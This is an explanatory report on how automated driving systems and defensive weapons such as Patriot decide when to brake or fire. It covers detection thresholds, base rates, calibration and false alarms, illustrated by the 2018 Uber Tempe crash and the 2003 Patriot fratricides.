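# How automated collision avoidance and defensive weapons cause unintended harm, and how that harm is limited

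## What is an automatic protective decision, and how can it do harm?

An automatic protective decision is a machine's choice to brake, steer or fire to prevent harm that is only seconds away. Cars, with or without a driver on board, make such decisions when they stop for a pedestrian, as do air-defence systems when they fire at an incoming missile. These machines exist because people often react too slowly. They also do unintended harm to people, which in both fields means harm that the designers and operators did not want, whoever is to blame for it. Much of the engineering and law around these machines exists to limit that harm.

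On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car was passing a queue of stopped vehicles near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at 17 miles per hour, or about 25 feet per second. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle in the queue and crossed quickly in front of it. The Waymo braked but hit her near its right headlight, causing minor injuries. This preliminary account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, had not yet determined a cause.

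The crew of a Patriot battery, the US Army's air and missile defence system, must judge what an object on the radar is, whose it is, whether it is hostile, and whether the rules of engagement allow a shot. Hawley (2017) sets out these questions in *Patriot Wars*, after more than 35 years of work on Patriot as an engineering psychologist. People on the ground may die if the battery holds its fire against a ballistic missile, and aircrew may die if it fires on a friendly jet. Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003.

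### From sensor to aftermath

Hawley divides the battery's work into four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. In a finer division that also fits the car, both machines sense, track, classify, predict, decide and act, and then a person or a machine has to deal with the consequences.

Sensors can miss a real object or report one that does not exist. A parked car, for example, can hide a child from cameras and laser scanners. In 2003, interference caused a Patriot radar to report a nonexistent ballistic missile.

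The software combines successive readings into a track, a running estimate of one object's position, motion and type. A track can be wrong even when every reading is accurate. The software may merge two people walking close together into one track. It may also treat a cyclist who reappears from behind a van as a new object, and lose time estimating her speed again. The later steps work from the track, so they inherit its mistakes unless another source of information corrects them.

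Classification labels the track as, say, a pedestrian or a plastic bag, or an airliner or a missile. Air defenders also use identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio exchange by which an aircraft shows that it is friendly. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply does not prove that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft may have a broken transponder.

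The software then projects the track forward. In the car, it estimates whether the person at the kerb will step out, and in the battery, where the missile will land. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that Israel's Iron Dome calculates where an incoming missile will detonate and may suggest letting it fall if nothing of value is there. An error at this step wastes an interceptor or, much worse, leaves a town undefended. On the road, it makes the car stop for someone who is only waiting, or keep driving towards someone who is about to step out.

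The system usually decides whether to act by comparing the predicted danger with a threshold that engineers or commanders chose in advance. A badly chosen threshold causes errors even when every step before the comparison was correct.

Acting takes time too, and the situation can change before the action is complete. A braking vehicle travels some distance before it stops. A Patriot PAC-3 interceptor switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. In one of the 2003 shootings, Hawley writes, the target missile did not exist, and the seeker picked up a Navy F-18 instead. The crew can abort an interceptor in flight, but only if someone realises in time that the shot was wrong.

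Decisions made after the automatic action can also do harm. In Santa Monica, a Waymo remote assistance agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to move to the kerb. A car that moves before anyone knows where the injured person is lying can do further harm. A battery crew also has to make decisions after firing, because it must work out whether the target is gone and whether to fire again.

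### Four kinds of harm

Errors along this chain lead to four kinds of harm, and each has a form on the road and a form in air defence.

| Kind of harm | Automated driving | Defensive weapons |
|---|---|---|
| A miss: no action, or late action, against a real threat | The car brakes too late for a pedestrian | A missile gets through to a ship or a town |
| A false alarm: action against a threat that is not there | The car brakes hard on a clear road and the vehicle behind runs into it | The battery fires at a friendly or civilian aircraft |
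| A right alarm with a harmful response | The car swerves away from one person and into another | The interceptor hits the missile and wreckage falls on people below |
| Harm after the first event | The car moves off while an injured person is in its path | The battery fires again at something harmless, or stands idle when a real attack comes |

When a false alarm leads to an attack on one's own or allied forces, the military calls it fratricide. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main US policy on such weapons, uses a wider term, "unintended engagement". It covers force against anyone or anything that commanders and operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage. The directive lists software errors, human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations among the possible causes, so a battery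 has still failed if an enemy tricks it into shooting at an airliner.

A machine could avoid every false alarm by never acting, but then it would protect nobody. The directive acknowledges that minimising failure "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets." Car makers face the same trade-off, although an unnecessary stop usually does far less harm than an unnecessary missile launch.

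One kind of harm can also lead to another. After the second fratricide of 2003, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission. Hawley thinks the order in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and that it was luck that no more missiles came.

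### Who is driving, and who is firing

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sets the standard terms for automation in road vehicles, with six levels based on who does the driving. At levels 0 to 2 a person drives, however much the car helps. SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), a one-page chart, gives lane centring or adaptive cruise control as an example of level 1, and both working together as level 2. At level 3 the car drives itself in some situations, such as a traffic jam, but the person must take over when alerted. A level 4 car, such as a driverless taxi, never needs a person to take over but drives only under set conditions, such as within a particular district. A level 5 car can drive itself everywhere and in all conditions.

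An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task at levels 3 to 5. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes by itself when a crash is imminent, is not an ADS. The chart lists AEB under level 0, while SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes it from the classification because it does not drive on a sustained basis. Under both, AEB steps in only for a moment and the human remains the driver throughout.

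This difference matters when judging a protective decision. AEB intervenes in an emergency that someone else's driving created. An ADS was already driving, so it also set the speed and lane position that led up to the emergency, and slowing down a few seconds earlier might have made the hard braking unnecessary.

In air defence, the corresponding distinction is between a human in the loop, who must approve each action, and a human on the loop, who can stop the machine but does not have to approve what it does. Patriot offers both. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it, so it will fire if the operator does nothing.

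The US directive defines these categories in nearly the same way. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, even if an operator supervises it and can override it. As the Congressional Research Service points out, these definitions depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. The definitions may change, because a 2026 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. US policy does not require a human in the loop, although Horowitz (2025) complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials often cite such a rule. The directive asks for a looser standard, "appropriate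 levels of human judgment".

What a weapon can do and how its crew uses it may also differ. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself but whose operators, according to the maker's chief executive in 2023, still make the final call on each target. Time pressure pushes the other way. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, describe five levels of control, from people deliberating over a specific target down to a program attacking with no human involvement. Two of the levels in between are a program that needs a person's approval before it attacks and a program that gives the person a short time in which to veto. In air defence, they argue, the first can collapse into the second: the approval is there on paper, but at machine speed the operator has only a few moments to object. (They count both arrangements as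 on the loop, whereas the more common usage puts any required approval in the loop.)

SIPRI counted 154 weapon systems with some autonomous targeting ability in 2017. In 50 of them, the software only advised a human, who decided whether to engage. Another 49 could engage without direct human involvement, and for 31 more it was unclear from public sources whether they could. Today's figures are probably higher. The 49 were mostly systems that protect ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles, generally with a human supervising. SIPRI has since noted that going directly from identification to engagement is dangerous because a false identification can kill at once.

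By the same standard, a level 4 taxi brakes with no human in the loop or on the loop. SAE defines remote assistance as giving the vehicle information or advice, and advice from someone in another state is unlikely to arrive within the second or two that matters. People therefore have less control, at least on paper, over a driverless car's individual protective decisions than over a Patriot battery's.

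### Which weapons count as defensive, and why speed favours automation

In this report, defensive weapons are those that intercept an attack already under way: air and missile defences, close-in guns and counter-drone systems. Patriot is an air and missile defence system, as is Aegis, the US Navy's ship-based combat system. Phalanx is a close-in gun used as a last line of defence on warships. According to Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the UK Parliament, Phalanx can reportedly track six targets at once, and in automatic mode it detects, tracks and engages incoming missiles without immediate human supervision. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists all three among weapons that can, under defined conditions, fire without a human pulling the trigger on each shot. It also lists loitering munitions such as the Israeli Harpy, but the Harpy seeks out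 and destroys enemy radars, so it is not defensive in this sense.

The label describes the system's job, but the hardware can do more. Close-in guns can also fire at small boats, and Bode and Watts mention a Russian model, the AK-630M-2, whose listed targets include people on shore. Some systems disable the attacker with electronic countermeasures instead of destroying it, which changes the harm a false alarm can do.

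Speed is the main argument for automation in both fields. Hawley writes that an engagement with a ballistic missile is too complex and too short for a person to take part in each step. An attacker who launches many missiles at once can also overwhelm a crew that has to approve every shot. Although Hawley criticizes how the Army used Patriot, he accepts that a high level of automation is necessary in such cases. Drones have also put time pressure on the approval process. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that in a September 2026 memo, the US Secretary of War told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. The memo speeds up approvals but does not change the rules on operational use.

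But the argument from speed applies to ballistic missiles and does not carry over to ordinary aircraft, where crews often have longer to look again. Speed also does not make the label on a track correct. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s that was meant to fight the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Little else flies at that height, and the tolerance for error in a nuclear war is very high. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, civilian traffic and ambiguous radar returns. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use the automatic mode. The case for using it came later, with ballistic missiles.

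### Fixed rules and learned classifiers

Most weapons that fire by themselves do not use machine learning, which is what people now usually mean by artificial intelligence. A fixed rule is a condition that a person wrote down, for example that an object above a certain speed on a certain path counts as a ballistic missile. A learned classifier is a program that learns to make distinctions by training on many labelled examples. A system can be autonomous with either one. Bode and Watts borrow the comparison of a robot vacuum cleaner, which finds its own way around a room without being very intelligent.

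Engineers can read a rule and see what it will do, but rules are brittle, Hawley's word for software that copes badly with unusual or ambiguous situations. A learned classifier may handle more variety, but its developers often cannot say how it reaches a result, and its behaviour becomes uncertain when the input differs a lot from the training examples. SIPRI gave this as the reason machine learning for target recognition was still experimental in 2017. The Iron Dome assessment described above used predefined criteria, and in 2021 Bode and Watts still discussed machine learning in air defence only as part of potential future systems.

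Developers of automated driving systems train neural networks on large amounts of recorded driving to detect pedestrians and other vehicles, and often to predict their movements. Many automatic emergency braking (AEB) systems combine a trained classifier, which identifies objects in camera images, with fixed rules about when to brake. Manufacturers publish few details about these systems, so finding out which part went wrong in a crash can require an official investigation.

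CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that a growing number of weapons, including air defences, now also use computer vision and other AI functions for tasks such as identifying targets. It adds that this does not by itself make them fully autonomous. Most documented accidents with defensive weapons happened before this change, and the software involved followed rules that people had written.

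## How does a machine decide when to brake or fire?

The decision to brake or fire depends on estimates of how long the machine can still wait and how likely the threat is to be real. The time can be calculated mostly from physics. The probability is harder to estimate because real threats are rare, sensors produce errors, and a classifier's confidence score can be badly wrong.

### How much room is left

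Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car travelling at 17.9 m/s (40 mph), 30 metres from a stationary lorry, has a time to collision of about 1.7 seconds. If the lorry were driving away at 10 m/s, the gap would close at 7.9 m/s and the time to collision would be about 3.8 seconds.

The car also needs room to stop. Braking from speed v at a steady deceleration a takes v²/2a metres, and during any delay t before the brakes work the car covers another v × t:

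stopping distance = v × t + v²/2a

A car travelling at 40 mph and braking hard, at 7 m/s², takes 23 metres to stop. If it brakes at once, it stops 7 metres short of the lorry, which is 30 metres ahead. With a one-second delay, it covers 18 metres before slowing, has 12 metres left, and hits the lorry at about 27 mph. With a half-second delay, it hits at about 11 mph. To avoid the lorry, it must start braking within 0.4 seconds.

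Because the formula squares the speed, a car at 80 mph needs more than 90 metres for braking alone. The time to collision at which it must start braking doubles from 1.3 seconds at 40 mph to 2.6 seconds at 80 mph, so a fixed trigger suits some speeds better than others. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) simulates an emergency-braking controller that triggers at 1.2 seconds. With the braking assumed here, that leaves ample time to stop at 20 mph but is slightly too late at 40 mph.

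Sensing, computing and the brakes all add to the delay. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a backup monitor for low speeds that has its own laser scanner (lidar) and can apply the brakes independently of the main driving software. Its danger zone extends ahead of the car by the stopping distance above plus a buffer. In the paper's simulations, the brakes do nothing for 0.2 seconds and then take another 0.15 seconds to build up force. The monitor also compares the deceleration the car needs with the deceleration available. In the lorry example, the car needs 5.3 m/s² at 30 metres and the full 7 m/s² 0.4 seconds later.

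Simple models of this kind can be quite accurate. *Certainty and Critical Speed for Decision Making* (López Rosado, Chien and colleagues, 2016) checked one against track tests of two cars with pedestrian braking systems. Safe-distance rules for automated vehicles start from the same physics.

In air defence, the interceptor has to reach the missile before the missile reaches its target, so the time left to fire is the time to impact minus the interceptor's flight time. In a hypothetical case, a missile will land in 90 seconds and the interceptor needs 30 seconds to reach it. The crew and the software then have 60 seconds before the interceptor must launch, or less if they want time for a second shot.

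### How sure is sure enough

Let p be the probability that the threat is real, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. A machine that acts will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Holding back has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

and solving for p gives the threshold:

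act when p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Motro, Ghosh and Bhat (2017), in *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection*, derive this rule for vehicles. They suggest that a designer might count an unnoticed collision as ten times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold is then 1/11, so the car should act when the chance of a collision reaches about 9%. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, write the same threshold as 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the number of false alarms a user would accept to avoid one missed object. The threshold falls from 50% when λ is 1 to about 1% when λ is 100.

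The formula can also be used to work out how bad a miss is assumed to be, compared with a false alarm, from the probability at which a system acts. Acting at a 20% chance implies that a miss is four times as bad, even if nobody chose that ratio. A weapon that follows fixed rules may never compute a probability, but its criteria still imply some ratio.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the machine does. The Dutch road-safety institute SWOV points out that an unnecessary warning does little harm, so designers of warning systems can err on the side of too many. Abrupt braking can endanger the traffic behind, so designers of braking systems lean towards not intervening. According to *Vision Zero* (2019), designers of AEB accepted more misses in return for an extremely low rate of false alarms, and confined the systems to low speeds, where a needless stop is less dangerous. The paper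 proposes braking earlier and more gently. This makes a false alarm less harmful, so designers can lower the threshold for braking, which should reduce misses.

US regulators have since set requirements on both kinds of error. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) requires AEB to respond to a vehicle ahead at up to 90 mph and to avoid contact in track tests at up to 62 mph. The rule also includes two false-activation tests, so a manufacturer cannot comply just by making the system more sensitive. Manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply, although the Department of Transportation is preparing a proposal to give them two more years, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

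In air defence, the harm from firing wrongly, relative to the harm from failing to fire, can change from one target to the next. A commander who fears a chemical warhead over a city would reasonably fire at a lower p than one who expects the missile to land in empty desert. The formula does not determine how much weight to give each harm.

### Why waiting helps, and what it uses up

Large, Harvey and colleagues note in *Exploring the Relationship between False Alarms and Driver Acceptance* that false interventions become more likely as time to collision gets longer. A pedestrian walking towards the kerb three seconds ahead of a car may still stop or turn. With one second left, the software has much less to predict. Waiting also provides more sensor readings, which help average out noise, and the software needs at least two positions to estimate how fast someone is moving.

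Each reading uses up distance, though. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) gives a formula for the number of readings a car is guaranteed before it must brake: the spare distance times the number of readings per second, divided by the speed and rounded down. The car in the lorry example has 7 metres to spare. At ten readings per second, it is guaranteed only three readings, or one if the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond.

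After each reading, the machine either acts or takes another reading. Waiting does little harm while the car can still stop in time. After that point, each further reading delays braking and raises the speed of the impact.

Acting late also raises the threshold, so the machine needs more certainty to justify acting. The formula above assumes that acting in response to a real threat prevents all of the harm. If braking now would prevent only half of it, the machine should count only half of C_miss, because the other half will happen anyway. If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold then rises from 9% to 17%.

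A car can brake gently while it gathers more sensor data, which uses up less distance than waiting at full speed. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) models a controller that can brake lightly, brake fully or not brake at all. If the car in the example brakes at 2 m/s² during its one-second delay, it hits the lorry at about 19 mph instead of 27. A missile battery has no equivalent of light braking, although its crew can sometimes abort an interceptor in flight.

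### Why rare threats produce so many false alarms

Even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if real threats are rare enough. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, counted 9 ballistic missiles fired at areas that Patriot was defending in the 2003 Iraq war, alongside some 41,000 coalition flights. As an illustration, with invented error rates that are not measurements of Patriot or any other system, a classifier might recognise 99% of missiles and mistake one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about 9 correct alarms and 4 false ones. Nearly a third of its alarms would be false, although it would classify 99.99% of friendly flights correctly.

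The result depends heavily on the false-classification rate:

| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles (invented rates) | Expected false targets | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 68% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 99.5% |

Better detection of missiles would barely change these shares, because there are only nine missiles to detect. Firing can be right even in the top row, where an alarm has an 18% chance of being real. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for firing is 9%, so the battery should fire. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the battery should not fire on the classifier's alarm alone.

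The base rate also changes with time and place. A new alarm is much more likely to be real during a missile attack than on a quiet day, and less likely to be real on a route that friendly aircraft use to return to base.

These calculations count each flight once, but several batteries may observe the same aircraft. The Defense Science Board noted that 60 fire units could make millions of observations of friendly aircraft. If all 60 units saw every flight, and each observation had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, there would be about 246 false classifications. The number of aircraft endangered depends on whether the errors are independent. Independent errors would be spread over about 245 different aircraft. If each error came from something about the aircraft itself, such as a broken IFF transponder, all 60 units would misjudge the same four aircraft.

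Independence matters just as much when a battery checks a target twice before firing. If the errors are independent, the chance that both checks misclassify a friendly flight is one in 100 million, and the expected number of false targets falls from 4 to 0.0004. If a broken transponder causes the error both times, there are still 4. If half of the errors repeat, 2 remain. An engineer who multiplies the two probabilities without checking for a shared cause could therefore underestimate the number of false targets by a factor of 10,000.

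Driving results are also easy to misread if base rates are ignored. Pan and colleagues simulated 200,000 encounters with a pedestrian-sized object crossing the car's path. Their monitor braked in 1.12% of the encounters that would have ended harmlessly, and in 75.8% of the collisions that prompt braking could have avoided. In those two groups, 97% of its braking commands were justified. But the simulation had only about two harmless crossings for each avoidable collision, and real streets have far more. With 1,000 harmless crossings for each avoidable collision (an invented ratio), the same monitor would make about 15 needless stops for every justified one.

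### When a confidence score is not a probability

The threshold formula needs a true probability, but a neural network supplies a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, which may not be an accurate probability. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) calls a detector calibrated when its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of its detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. Training fits the scores to one collection of images, with its own mix of objects and weather, so they may not be reliable in other conditions. Neural networks are often overconfident even on data like that used in training.

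Researchers measure the problem by sorting detections into groups by score and comparing each group's average score with the share of its detections that are correct. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) reports errors of 8.6 percentage points for a camera-based driving detector and 15.5 for a lidar-based one on recordings from city streets. The errors rose to 13.0 and 22.5 on versions of the recordings with ten kinds of artificial sensor corruption.

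Engineers can often correct the scores after training by fitting a curve from each score to the observed rate of correct detections. In the same study, a standard correction of this kind, fitted separately for each type of object, cut the errors to 3.0 and 1.9 on ordinary recordings, but they were still above 7 on the corrupted ones. Beemelmanns and colleagues also tried a method that accounts for how closely each detection resembles the training examples. It helped only slightly on the corrupted recordings, but it did better when they calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where the error fell from 5.1 to 3.6.

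Poor calibration in bad weather is common, but some detectors avoid it. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports calibration errors of no more than 0.03, or 3 percentage points, in all weather conditions for detectors of the YOLO family, a fast and widely used design. DETR, a detector with a different design, had the largest errors.

The effect of a wrong score depends on the stakes and on where on the scale the error lies. Motro and colleagues show that if the estimate of p is off by at most ε, the expected extra cost of a decision is at most ε × (C_false + C_miss). A car with a 9% threshold brakes whether the estimated chance of a collision is 85% or 95%, but an error near 9% can change whether it brakes. Taylor and colleagues' corrected scores were accurate overall on ordinary driving images, but in fog, about 17% of the detections rated near 9% were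 real objects, so a car using that threshold would discard some objects it should keep.

Calibration error covers only the objects that a detector reports, so a detector with a low error can still miss objects. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that ordinary detectors give no estimate of uncertainty for areas where they report nothing, so a planner may treat those areas as safe. In tests by Taylor and colleagues, the detector missed 11 to 18% of objects even with the threshold set almost to zero, and better calibration of the reported scores would not recover them.

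Weather can also make the confidence score fluctuate. In a rainy night-time test, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found that confidence rose, dropped and then recovered, which left the car less room to react. If a braking rule requires steady confidence, a drop like this can restart the waiting period before the car brakes.

Unfamiliar objects cause a different problem, because a detector learns only a fixed list of classes. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) includes debris, animals and unfamiliar types of vehicle among the objects outside those classes. According to *Detecting What Matters* (2025), the detector may miss such an object or label it as something familiar with an overconfident score. The benchmark *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) counts both errors. A high score can therefore mean only that an object looks more like a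 car than like any other class the detector has learned.

Out-of-distribution detection is meant to flag inputs that differ from the training data. It needs its own threshold, so it also produces false alarms and misses. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tests its method partly by setting the threshold low enough to catch 95% of the pixels belonging to unknown objects, then measuring how many ordinary pixels it flags by mistake. A car that braked for every flag would still make many unnecessary stops, because many unfamiliar things are harmless.

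Deliberate deception is harder still to handle, because an attacker can choose errors that last. Ganiuly and colleagues argue that designers of braking controllers expect perception errors to be rare, brief and unrelated to one another. In simulation, they fed false detection data to simple rule-based controllers, without physically attacking a sensor. When the vehicle ahead vanished from the data for more than 0.4 seconds, the car crashed in 27.3% of the highway runs. When they inserted a phantom obstacle, it braked hard in 41.8%. A decoy can deceive a radar in the same way by producing the same false reading on every sweep, so repeated sweeps no longer count as independent evidence.

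### What it costs to suppress false alarms

Designers often require several detections in a row before the machine acts. Suppose, with invented rates, that each camera frame has a 1% chance of showing a phantom and a 90% chance of showing a real pedestrian. If the frames are independent, three phantoms in a row occur one time in a million, but three correct detections in a row occur only 73% of the time. If bad weather cuts the detection rate to 70% per frame, that figure falls to 34%. The lorry example left time for just three readings, so one missed frame would make three detections in a row impossible in that time.

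In simulations by Ganiuly and colleagues, a three-frame rule cut false emergency braking by 63.7%. Most of the phantoms that had triggered braking lasted less than 0.3 seconds, so the rule suited the errors the researchers had chosen. An attacker who can keep a phantom in view longer will get past the rule.

Pan and colleagues show how such rules can make a system miss collisions. Their monitor scans ten times a second and generally brakes only after two or three consecutive scans pass the test. It failed to respond to only 0.05% of avoidable collisions when a vehicle ahead braked, but to 24.2% when a pedestrian-sized object crossed suddenly, because it had only a few scans in which to estimate the object's motion and detect the urgency. The higher miss rate would be hard to defend in a car's only braking system, but the designers accept it because the monitor is a last resort and they expect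 the main driving system to deal with pedestrians who are visible for longer.

A fixed delay before braking has a similar effect, but it leaves less distance to stop every time, even when the first reading was clear. Uber built such a delay, lasting one second, into its test cars.

Another option is to ignore objects outside the car's expected path, such as parked cars and kerbs. Pan and colleagues tested this in simulation by placing an obstacle at the outer edge of the path, mostly on bends. When the system checked a simple slanted box ahead of the car, it always detected the obstacle, but often too late on tight bends, and the car crashed in 36.1% of the trials. When it checked a narrow strip traced from the car's rear corners, it missed the obstacle in 57.7%. When it checked a region that followed the whole sweep of the car's body, it detected the obstacle every time and prevented every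 crash. In this case, a better-shaped region reduced misses without simply being wider.

Changing the threshold trades misses against false alarms more directly. Taylor and colleagues found that a threshold set to miss 20% of objects on clear days missed 28 to 36% at night. Lowering it enough to bring night misses back to 20% produced 43 to 117 false detections per image. These are raw detections in single images, and later steps would remove many of them before a car braked, but they show how many false detections can come with catching a few more objects. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) found the same pattern with simulated robots. Putting more weight on misses raised the share of collisions predicted from 96.6% to 98.4%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 41% to 80%. The paper describes the less sensitive setting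 as more practical for most uses.

Slowing down avoids part of this trade-off, because a slower car needs less distance to stop and has more time to check what its sensors detected. When Ganiuly and colleagues made their simulated car slow down whenever its perception became unstable, highway crashes after a vehicle vanished from the data fell from 27.3% of runs to 9.4%. Average travel time rose by 6.8%. An air-defense battery cannot slow an incoming missile, so it has to gain time in other ways, such as detecting the missile earlier.

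To tune any of these settings, engineers also have to know which past alarms were false, which is hard to tell once the machine has acted. If a car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. In a simulation, researchers can run the same encounter again without the braking, as Pan and colleagues did. For real interventions, *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) proposes rules for separating justified interventions from false ones.

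## Why do automated vehicles hit what they should have avoided?

An automated vehicle's software may detect a person early but mistake her for something else or misjudge where she is going. Its sensors may miss something in plain view. A parked vehicle may hide a child until the last second, and then the outcome depends mostly on how fast the automated vehicle was already going.

### Tempe: a pedestrian with the wrong label

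On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with an automated driving system (ADS) that it was still developing, which used lidar, radar and cameras. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The road was dry and lit, and nothing blocked the view. These details come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB's final report on the crash.

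The system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead. Braking hard, at 7 m/s², the car needed about 28 metres to stop, so it had nearly four times the room it needed. The car's log shows what happened to its estimate of her:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
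| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
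| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Two design rules turned the unstable labels into wrong predictions. One rule gave each type of object a typical goal. The software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. The other rule discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed, which left the software with no estimate of the object's speed or direction. As a result, the software usually treated the pedestrian as stationary after each new label, although she was walking across the road. When a label lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, parallel to the car.

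The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian. That label might have helped, but the software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk, and the nearest one was 380 feet away. It could still have predicted from her movement that she would cross, but only if it had kept labelling her a pedestrian from one reading to the next.

Uber knew that people cross outside crosswalks. It trained its operators to watch for them, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. A trained classifier may have produced the unstable labels, but engineers decided what the software would do when a label changed, and they did not include crossing outside a crosswalk in its list of goals.

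### The one-second wait

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right around the woman. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second.

In an emergency, Uber's software delayed braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. Uber told investigators that the delay was meant to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. But it applied only in emergencies, when the car had no distance to spare.

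After the one-second delay, the software calculated that the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision. Uber's design ruled out hard braking just to make a collision less severe, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before it hit the woman at 39 mph.

The logged speeds allow an estimate of how much the wait raised the impact speed. When the wait began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and needed nearly 27 metres to stop at 7 m/s². Full braking from that instant would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. But Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, longer than it had before reaching her. With that limit, it would still have reached her at over 30 mph even without the wait. These figures assume that she would have been in the same place when the slower car arrived,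 but she might have walked clear.

To stop within its braking limits, the car had to start braking a little over two seconds before the impact. At that point the software still predicted that she would travel along the next lane. By the time the wait began, the car could no longer stop, so the wrong prediction did more harm than the wait.

Uber changed all of this after the crash. Its updated software kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. The company removed the wait, allowed hard braking even when a collision was unavoidable, and let the braking build up four times as fast. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45, so this is weak evidence about false alarms at the old speed. Uber also simulated the crash with software from September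 2018, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is encouraging, but Uber's engineers already knew which crash the software had to avoid.

### The missing backups

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking (AEB), which could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. The two companies regarded the systems as incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's when they conflicted.

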